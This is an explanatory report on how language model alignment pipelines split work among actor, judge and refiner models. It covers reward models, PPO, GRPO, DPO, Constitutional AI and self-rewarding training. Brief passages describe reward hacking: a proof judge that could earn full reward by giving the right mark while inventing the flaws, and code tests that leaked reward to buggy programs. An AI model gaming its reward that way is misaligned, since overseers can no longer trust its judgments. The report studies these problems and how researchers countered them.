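# One model in several roles or separate actor, judge and refiner models in language model alignment

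## What do the actor, the judge and the refiner do in alignment training?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine the probabilities. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model learns to continue huge amounts of existing text. After pretraining, the model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions or decline harmful requests. Alignment training then adjusts the weights to make the model behave as its developers and users intend.

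Much of alignment training runs as a loop with up to three roles. An actor writes an answer to a prompt, a judge scores the answer, and a refiner rewrites it. One model can fill all three roles, with a different instruction for each, or each role can have its own model. Developers have tried both setups and many in between.

### One prompt through the three roles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) works through an example in which a user's prompt *x* asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The actor samples an answer *y* at random from its probability distribution over answers to that prompt, written *y* ~ A(· | *x*). In the example, the actor gives a bad answer, cheerfully recommending a fictional hacking app. A second sample might be different, and training depends on that variation because it gives the judge better and worse answers to tell apart.

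The judge takes the prompt and the answer and returns a score, *s* = J(*x*, *y*). The score may be a mark out of five, a probability or an accept-or-reject decision. A judge that rates harmlessness should give the wifi answer a low score.

The refiner usually works from a critique *c*, a written account of what is wrong with the draft. In the example, the critique is that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The refiner then draws a revision, *y′* ~ R(· | *x*, *y*, *c*), which advises the user against the idea. Some methods omit the critique. In the self-refinement procedure of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the second prompt contains only the draft and a request to review and improve it.

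Papers divide and name these jobs differently. In *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the "verifier" writes critiques, while in other work a verifier only accepts or rejects answers. The important difference is what each role outputs: a score, a critique or a new answer.

Training can use the actor's answers, the judge's scores and the refiner's revised answers to update a model's weights. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given texts, here the revised answers. The scores can also be used to sort answers into preferred and rejected pairs, or serve directly as the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains the actor to increase.

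Motwani and colleagues show how to train every role from one set of final grades. For each question they sample *n* answers, then *n* critiques of each answer, then *n* revisions for each critique, which makes *n*³ chains (27 if *n* is 3). They check only the revisions against the known solution, marking each 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A critique's value is the average mark of its revisions, and a first answer's value is the average value of its critiques. Any output with a value above 0.5 counts as a good example for its role, so a wrong first answer can count as good if the later steps usually correct it.

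### The separate reward model

When the correct answer is known, a simple program can judge the model's response. Most requests to a chatbot have no known correct answer, and asking a person to grade every sampled response is too slow. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the pipeline that became the standard solution in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, a pretrained text predictor, into InstructGPT.

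The team hired about 40 contractors as labellers. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked four to nine sampled answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to train the actor to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

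A reward model of this classic kind is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), instead of probabilities for the next token. It learns from pairs. If labellers preferred *y*⁺ to *y*⁻, training lowers the loss

−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer; a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Only differences count, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

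Noise in the labels carries over to such a judge. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The reward models were still accurate enough to be useful, since labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

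InstructGPT had an actor and a judge but no refiner. The judge was a separate reward model with 6 billion parameters. It was still related to the actor, because it started from a GPT-3 model that had already gone through the first fine-tuning step.

### From scores to new weights

The InstructGPT team used PPO (proximal policy optimization, where "policy" means the actor). PPO trains the actor to produce text with higher reward, while a penalty keeps it close to a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the actor from before reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, the actor can drift towards odd texts that the reward model can't score reliably.

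PPO also needs a baseline, because a reward of 0.7 is better than expected on a hard prompt but worse than expected on an easy one. Another network, the value model, predicts the reward still to come at each token, and PPO compares the actual reward with this prediction. The value model is used only during training. It is traditionally called the "critic", although it outputs only numbers. To avoid confusion, this report always uses "critique writer" for the author of written feedback on a finished answer, which a refiner can act on.

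GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. The actor answers the same prompt several times, 64 times in the original experiments, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline. Each answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

and every token in the answer gets that same advantage. Suppose the actor tries a maths problem eight times and two answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25, the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight fail, no answer differs from the average and the judge's scores give the actor nothing to learn from.

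*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO saves memory by not keeping a second set of weights for the value model, which forecasts rewards. GRPO still needs a way to produce the rewards themselves.

DPO (direct preference optimization) goes further and removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result. If an actor maximises reward under the penalty described above, with strength β, then its best possible probabilities are the reference model's, multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the actor:

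*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log( π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) ) + a term that depends only on *x*

Here π is the trained actor and π_ref the reference. The last term requires a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss leaves a formula that contains only the actor, the reference and the labelled pairs. Training then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with more weight on pairs that the actor currently ranks wrongly.

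DPO still requires judging, but at an earlier stage, when a person or a model decides which answer in each pair is preferred.

### Models take over the judging and the revising

Later in 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI added a refiner to the pipeline and replaced part of the human judging. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote a set of 16 principles for each of the method's two stages.

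In the first stage, a single model served as actor, judge and refiner. The team had trained this assistant only to be helpful. It answered about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Only the wording of the request distinguished the three jobs, and the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. The team corrected this by including worked examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

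The second stage added separate judges. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model received a multiple-choice question about which was less harmful. Its probabilities for the two options became training labels for a preference model, also called a reward model. The preference model still learned helpfulness from about 135,000 human comparisons. Reinforcement learning against this preference model produced the final assistant, which crowdworkers rated more harmless than models trained on human feedback.

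Constitutional AI used one model to draft and revise answers and a different one to supply the reward, although people often describe it as a model correcting itself. Bai and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write the answer pairs and then started reinforcement learning from that same model, so that the preference model would train on answers much like those it would later score, at least early in that stage. Researchers call such data on-policy because it comes from the current actor or a model close to it.

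The feedback model's choices reached the actor only through a reward model that outputs a single number. A generative judge removes that step. According to *RRC* (2026), a discriminative reward model maps an answer straight to a number, while a generative one writes text, often a chain of reasoning, before it gives its preference. That text must still be converted into a reward. In the scheme that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge receives one criterion from a marking guide and answers true or false. The actor earns that criterion's weight if the judge answers true, and nothing otherwise.

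Early generative judges were ordinary models with a careful prompt. Developers then began to fine-tune them, and more recently to train them with reinforcement learning (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 2026). The judge in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), for example, was trained with reinforcement learning to read a mathematical proof, list any problems and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. It received less reward the further its score was from an expert's.

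That left a loophole, because a judge could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to check whether the listed problems were real, and multiplied the first judge's reward by its score. On held-out proofs, the second judge's average score for the quality of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the first judge's marks did not change. Scoring and critique writing are evidently separable skills, even within one model, so a judge that marks proofs accurately may still critique them poorly.

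### The range of arrangements

At one end of the range, a single model plays every role while it is being trained. In *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes eight answers to a prompt, then scores all eight in response to a second prompt. GRPO uses those scores as rewards. In this self-judging setup, the judge changes at every training step because the model's weights change.

The judge can also be a frozen copy of the actor, which stays unchanged while the actor trains. In one of the baselines in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), the actor starts from the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, and a frozen copy of the same model decides whether each answer is correct. The copy receives the question, the evidence and one proposed answer, but no answer key.

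Adapters are a middle course between using one model for every role and training a separate model for each. Several roles can share one frozen base model, each with its own adapter. The usual kind is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's large weight matrices and trains only the thin ones. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-64 adapter (the thin matrices are 64 numbers wide) has about 3% as many numbers as the matrix itself. Smaller adapters train far fewer parameters. For GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning.

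In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained workflows including one in which a generator answers and an evaluator returns a verdict and a critique. If the verdict is anything other than "correct", the answer goes back to the generator, which also acts as the refiner. They trained this workflow once with a separate adapter for each role and once with a single adapter for both.

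Fully separate models can still be closely related. Motwani and colleagues start their generator, critique writer and refiner from one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and then train each independently. Shao and colleagues' proof writer starts each round of training as a copy of the judge. The judge can also be a larger model from the same family as the actor. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) trains the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to refine its own answers and uses the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to grade them against reference solutions. The models are least related when they come from different developers, as in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), which trains Alibaba's Qwen models and uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to check the answers.

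The question "does a pipeline use one model or several?" covers whether the roles share weights, whether the judge changes during training, and whether the models have a common origin.

| Arrangement | Example | Shared weights? | Does the judge change? | Common origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same live weights | Lu and colleagues | Yes | At every step | Yes |
| Frozen copy | *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* | Only at the start | No | Yes |
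| One base, an adapter per role | Zeng and colleagues | The base only | Yes, through its own adapter | Yes |
| Separate models from one base | Shao and colleagues | No | Between rounds | Yes |
| Larger judge, same family | *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* | No | No | Same family |
| Different families | Aggarwal and colleagues, with GPT-OSS-120B | No | No | No |

Whether the judge is separate from the actor and whether it keeps training are different choices. Lu and colleagues object to the standard pipeline because the judge stays fixed while the actor improves. This is a fair objection to frozen judges, but a separate judge need not be frozen. *DeepSeekMath* had already described a version of GRPO in which a separate reward model kept training on the actor's latest answers, mixed with 10% older data. An experiment that compares a shared judge that keeps training with a separate, frozen one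 changes both factors at once, so its result cannot show which mattered.

Judges also differ in where they come from. A frozen copy of the actor and a judge from another developer both stay fixed while the actor learns, but only the copy started with the actor's gaps in knowledge.

A pipeline can also change its arrangement between stages. Motwani and colleagues use a single set of weights for all three roles while they collect data, and split it into separate models only for training. Shao and colleagues instead train the proof writer against a separate judge, but in their most compute-intensive search for competition proofs, the finished proof writer fills all three roles. It writes 64 candidate proofs for a problem, checks each one 64 times and revises the best.

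## What abilities does each role demand of a model?

A model that is good at one of the three roles is not necessarily good at the others. The actor needs to write only one good answer to a prompt, while the judge must be right about any answer the actor might write, including rare and strange ones.

### Writing a good answer

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both actors and judges. It measures an actor by its pass rate, the share of its sampled answers to a problem that are correct, estimated from 64 samples per problem. An actor with a pass rate of 90% serves most users well, however bad the other 10% of its answers are.

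Training also requires the actor to succeed at least occasionally. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO mathematically and find that an actor with no chance of answering a prompt correctly stays that way. Training can, however, make a rare right answer common.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A judge that accepts or rejects answers has a true-positive rate, the share of right answers it accepts, and a false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Either rate alone can mislead. For example, a judge that accepts every answer has a perfect true-positive rate of 1, but its false-positive rate is also 1.

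Discrimination combines the two:

discrimination = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Youden's index is the share of right answers that a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate scores 0, whether it accepts nearly all of them or nearly none. A judge that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative score. Many papers report the true-negative rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, or 1 minus the false-positive rate.

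Discrimination matters for training because its sign sets the direction in which the actor moves. Suppose an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Right answers then earn the true-positive rate on average, and wrong answers earn the false-positive rate. If σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, GRPO therefore gives right answers an average advantage over wrong ones of

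(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) ÷ σ

If the judge's discrimination is positive, training shifts probability towards correct answers. If it is zero, the actor drifts, and if it is negative, the actor gets worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when discrimination was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, an actor trained by a noisy judge with positive discrimination learns more slowly but reaches the same final result.

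Real errors are less evenly spread than artificial noise. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training against real code tests that pass some faulty programs. Training did not amplify the faulty programs, as the theory predicts for a judge with positive discrimination. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to real bugs, concentrated in particular tasks, and the averages did not show this.

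How well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones also depends on which model wrote them. Zhou and colleagues had each of 15 models judge answers from all 15. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak actor, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak actors tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong ones built coherent arguments on an early error. A judge that works well at the start of training may therefore do worse as the actor improves.

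Harder problems mainly lowered the judges' true-positive rate. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so a judge that got the problem wrong could reject a right answer. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Judging seems to draw on the ability to answer, and across all problems the better solvers were also the better judges. That relation did not hold on hard maths problems, where even the best judges levelled off at a discrimination of about 0.3.

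### Finding the fault and mending it

A critique writer has to find the fault and describe it in a way that the refiner can act on, whereas a verdict shows only that something is wrong. *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) gives critiques a fixed structure: the type of error, optionally with its position, a hint or both. For a maths word problem, a critique might be that the operator in the first equation is incorrect.

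A small actor wrote the correct equation for 34.1% of word problems after ordinary fine-tuning, 31.5% after reinforcement learning with a numerical reward, and 47.2% with structured critiques. For a larger actor, the figures were 46.7%, 48.2% and 53.8%. The actors with critiques also received them at test time, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better training and how much from the extra help.

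When an answer is a chain of reasoning, it matters a great deal that a critique identifies the first faulty step, because pointing to a later one can leave the refiner building on the same mistake. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write their reasoning one step at a time. When an answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, discarded it and everything after it, and continued from the steps that remained. The team checked the model's choice of step against the consensus of three Claude models. The model reached the right answer 2.7 times as often when the steps it kept were free of errors as when they still contained the original mistake.

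The refiner then has to fix the answer, and how hard this is depends on how precisely the feedback identifies what to fix. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items. When the feedback listed the items that an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 went from under 20% to 98.4% in five turns. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, gained only 28.7 points. The feedback came from the same checklist as the grade, so it told the refiner nearly everything it had to fix.

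*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left more for the refiner to work out. The feedback model had the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, but could not reveal the answer. After ten attempts at competition maths problems, the best models' accuracy was still 15–25% below what they would have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the refiner failed to use clear and accurate feedback. The refiner revised only wrong answers, so the experiment could not measure how often refiners change right answers to wrong ones.

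Strong refiners also rely less on feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the issues in naturally occurring responses without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it.

How well a model notices its own errors may not predict how well it corrects them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its own wrong answers to school maths problems but corrected only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes works even when the model hasn't noticed its mistake. The models are old and the test was small, but the gap between the two detection rates is too large to be chance.

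### How the abilities combine

Suppose an actor writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right. The judge flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, so its discrimination is 0.7 (0.8 − 0.1). The refiner receives 32 wrong answers and 6 right ones. It fixes half of the wrong ones, which adds 16 right answers, and breaks a fifth of the right ones, which removes 1.2. The number of right answers rises from 60 to 74.8.

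Now suppose the judge flags 30% of right and wrong answers alike, so its discrimination is zero. The refiner receives 12 wrong answers and 18 right ones. It again fixes half of the wrong answers, but this time it breaks half of the right ones. That adds 6 right answers and removes 9, so the total number of right answers falls to 57.

Both the judge and the refiner changed between the two cases. Changing one at a time shows which mattered more:

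| Right answers after revision, out of 100 | Refiner breaks a fifth of flagged right answers | Refiner breaks half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags 80% of wrong and 10% of right answers | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| Judge flags 30% of both | 62.4 | 57.0 |

With these numbers, the judge matters far more than the refiner. A refiner that often damages right answers does little harm behind a good judge, because it rarely receives right answers. In the lower left cell, revision helps even though the judge gives the refiner no information. The refiner does the discriminating itself in that case, because it is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to damage a right one.

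In general, the change in the number of right answers is

(wrong answers × share flagged × share mended) − (right answers × share flagged × share broken)

As the actor improves, the first term shrinks and the second grows. If 90 of the 100 answers are correct at the start, the good judge and careful refiner add only 2.2 correct answers, while the bad judge and careless refiner lose 12.

Samanta and colleagues report results for eight models that checked and revised their own reasoning without an answer key. Over all rounds of checking, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of right ones, a discrimination of about 0.5. Revision fixed 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and broke 3.9% of those that were right. At these rates, an actor that first got 60 of 100 answers right would end up with about 62. If the same rates held for better actors, revision would break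 more answers than it fixed once more than about 73% of the first answers were right.

### When judging is easier than answering

In these examples a refiner repairs the answers. A model can also improve by filtering: it samples many answers, keeps the ones it accepts as judge, and trains on them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, show that this kind of self-improvement depends on what they call the generation-verification gap. In the simplest case, the gap is

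accuracy of the answers that the judge keeps − accuracy of all the actor's answers

The general definition replaces accuracy with any measure of quality and lets the judge weight answers instead of only keeping or dropping them.

For a judge that accepts or rejects, the gap follows from the two rates. If a share *p* of the answers is right, then

gap = *p*(1 − *p*) × discrimination ÷ share of answers accepted

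The good judge in the example accepts 62 of the 100 answers, and 54 of those are right. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 87%, so the gap is 27 points. The judge that flags 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones has a gap of zero, because the answers it accepts are no more accurate than the ones it rejects.

If the actor learns to imitate the kept answers perfectly, its accuracy rises by the size of the gap; otherwise it may gain less. Self-improvement therefore needs a model whose judgments contain information that its first answers do not reflect.

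Sudoku should be easier to check than to solve, because solving takes search while checking only requires looking at each row, column and box. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 solved 8.8% of them, and when it checked its own answers, accuracy among those it kept was 17 points higher. Smaller models in the same family gained about zero from checking. A model may therefore lack the ability to check answers even on a task where checking is easier in principle.

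Results on school maths problems were similar, with almost no gap for the smallest models. Larger models removed a larger share of the remaining errors. The gap also grew when a stronger model judged and shrank when a stronger model answered, which fits the falling rejection rates in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

The same 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% of factual questions correctly, but filtering by its own judgment improved accuracy by less than one point, and the smaller models did no better. Song and colleagues suggest that checking doesn't help here because a model either learned the fact or didn't.

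*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies that explanation. The study fine-tuned eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the old ones before the ability to recognise them. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were better at recognising than producing stock prices and basketball scores that had moderate coverage in the training data, but showed no such gap where coverage was very low or very high.

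The two findings are compatible. Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models about candidate answers that the experimenters supplied, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own. A model's own wrong answers are ones it already rated as likely, so they are probably harder for it to reject. The models also judged poorly after the team replaced an invented fact with a new version. They generated the new answer but accepted both it and the old one as correct.

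Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual and computational gaps from aesthetic ones, where a model can prefer a better piece of writing that it could not have written. Much of what alignment training rewards in a chatbot, such as tone or helpfulness, is closer to aesthetic. Aesthetic gaps are also the hardest to measure because there is no answer key.

Even a positive gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of sampling, filtering and training. The rate was about the same for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. Given many attempts at a problem, the trained model was less likely than before to find a correct answer at least once, perhaps because the judge had thrown out rare correct answers.

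### Strong provers that check proofs poorly

Mathematical proofs test both abilities on the same material. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on proving 245 problems at undergraduate and doctoral level, and separately on judging 888 model-written proofs that experts had marked. The table gives results for six of the eleven models. The discrimination column is computed from the two columns before it.

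| Model | Score on undergraduate proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 70.6% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5 | 94.0% | 49.0% | 0.43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2% | 38.7% | 0.34 |

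Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost three times as high as gpt-oss-120b at writing proofs, yet the two were nearly identical as judges. Both accepted about 95% of valid proofs and well over half of the invalid ones. If half of a batch of proofs were valid, keeping just those that gpt-oss-120b accepted would raise the valid share to only about 61%, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5.

These figures are based only on the verdict. When the judge also had to give a sound reason, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 35% of the invalid proofs and gpt-oss-120b only 32%. Across all the models, this stricter standard lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12 percentage points, so a fair number of correct rejections rested on poor critiques. Shao and colleagues had trained a second judge to deal with this problem.

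Skill at proving is partly related to skill at judging. Kong and colleagues compared how models ranked at each task on 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Proving correlated strongly with rejecting invalid proofs (0.78) but only weakly with overall judging (0.21), because the better provers also tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49). GPT-5.5, for example, often treated a conventional omission or unusual notation as a serious error.

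The benchmark is deliberately hard because it uses proofs on which a checking model gave inconsistent verdicts, so error rates on ordinary proofs should be lower. A judge can also improve without becoming a better prover. Kong and colleagues trained a specialised judge and had it check each proof eight times, accepting the proof only if all eight checks found it valid. Repeated checking raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell by only two percentage points.

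### Revision without outside help

A model that revises its own answer without feedback has to do all of these jobs itself. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks when nobody told them which answers were wrong, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Critics pointed out that some earlier successes had relied on an answer key to decide what to revise. In the terms used above, an answer key is a judge with a discrimination of 1, so the refiner never receives a right answer that it could break.

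Evidence on whether newer models can correct themselves unaided is mixed. Lee and colleagues tested 34 of them on RefineBench and found that most did not improve substantially over five turns when they had to find the faults themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Large models did very well on the same problems once they had a list of what was missing, so the obstacle must have been finding the faults. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), however, reports significant gains from unaided correction, particularly on complex tasks that take several reasoning steps. Methods that used outside resources gave steadier results.

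The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Stav and colleagues gave five models several kinds of problem and asked them to revise each answer once. One kind was satisfiability, where the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Every model scored higher on these problems after revising. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, but a model that could not recognise a right answer would have changed many more right answers to wrong ones.

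On expert-level multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's score from 13.5% to 20%, but the model also changed most of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. Of all its answers, 15% went from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. On another multiple-choice test, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and made 13.25% wrong, so its score was almost unchanged. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell.

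*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models overlooked errors in their own output but corrected the same kind of error when it came from outside, so missing knowledge does not always explain a failure to self-correct. Starting the model's next sentence with a word such as "But" or "However" led it to correct some of the errors it had overlooked.

Revising over several rounds does not solve the problem of telling right answers from wrong ones. When Samanta and colleagues let models repeatedly check and revise their answers, the models flagged a growing share of the remaining wrong answers, but also of the remaining right ones. This is probably partly a selection effect, because a right answer leaves the loop as soon as the judge accepts it. The right answers that remain in later rounds are therefore mostly ones the judge has already misjudged.

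## How can one model be trained both to answer and to judge?

A generative judge writes its verdicts as text, just as an actor writes its answers, so one model can learn both jobs from a mixture of examples. The judge's scores can be used to train the answers, but training the judge requires a separate signal of which verdicts are good. Developers have used human rankings and the model's own evaluations of its verdicts.

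### A model that scores its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they took prompts for which people had ranked several answers. A fine-tuned model explained its assessment of each answer and gave a score out of five, and they kept the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking.

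The model then went through two rounds of the following loop:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preferred and rejected pair, unless they tie. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

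The team tested the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 judge compares them with GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the same 805 prompts. The model won 9.94% of the comparisons after the initial fine-tuning, 15.38% after one round of the loop and 20.44% after two. Its average answer also grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. Model judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the gain may be due to length. However, the researchers also preferred the later versions when they voted blind on answers to 50 prompts.

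The gains were smaller in maths and reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later adapted the method to maths by having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

The loop improved judging much less than answering. Without the judging examples, the fine-tuned model put 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people had. Adding those 1,630 examples, which were based on human rankings, raised this to 78.7%. The two rounds of the loop then raised it only to 80.4% and 81.7%.

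Judging lagged because the DPO pairs contained only answers, so nothing in the loop rewarded accurate verdicts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging still improved because the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge.

The loop also depended on the judging examples. When the team left them out, the model gave nearly every answer a 4. So many answers tied that the first round produced only 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964, and the model improved far less.

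### Judging as one more instruction

A month later, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind RefineBench, introduced SELF-JUDGE in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*. Their judging prompt contains a question and two answers, and the model picks the better one by replying with a single token, A or B. The model can therefore learn both roles from ordinary preference data. It learns to answer by imitating the preferred answer in each pair, and to judge by predicting which answer was preferred.

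After this fine-tuning, the team made two copies of the model, kept training the first and froze the second. At each step, the first copy wrote two answers to a prompt, the frozen copy chose between them, and DPO updated the first copy. The frozen copy compared each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the answer that came first. DPO needs a frozen reference model anyway, so the judge used no extra memory.

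The team trained Llama 2 7B on human preferences about helpfulness and tested it on the first version of AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. SELF-JUDGE won 44.9% of comparisons, while PPO with a separate reward model won 33.5%.

Most of that gap probably comes from the training method, not the shared weights. With the same judging model but answers sampled before training began, the win rate was only 32.0%. When the judging model supplied rewards for PPO, the win rate was between 26% and 30%, worse than with the separate reward model. The high score required both fresh answers and DPO. On a second dataset, labelled by GPT-4, SELF-JUDGE scored 80.75% and plain DPO, with no judge during training, scored 80.25%.

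### Judging the judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a way to train the judge inside the self-rewarding loop. It adds a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgments of the same answer and decides which is more accurate. The same model plays all three roles.

In each round, the model writes seven answers to a prompt and judges each one 11 times. The team selects the answer whose scores vary the most, since the judge is least certain about it. The model then compares the judgments of that answer two at a time to rank them. The best and worst judgments form a DPO pair that trains the model as a judge, and the best and worst answers form another that trains it as an actor. To stop answers from growing longer, the team prefers the shortest of the top-scoring answers.

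The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. Over four rounds, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the advantage of long answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The older self-rewarding loop, with the same control on length, reached 35.5%, so most of the improvement came from that loop and the meta-judge added about four points.

The evidence that the judge itself improved is weak. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had labelled, the original model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time and the final model 57.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The older loop ended at 53.0%, so training the judge may mainly have prevented a decline. In another test, each model picked the best and worst of seven of its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with the choices of the final model trained with the meta-judge 64.5% of the time, and with those of the final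 model trained without it 64.4% of the time.

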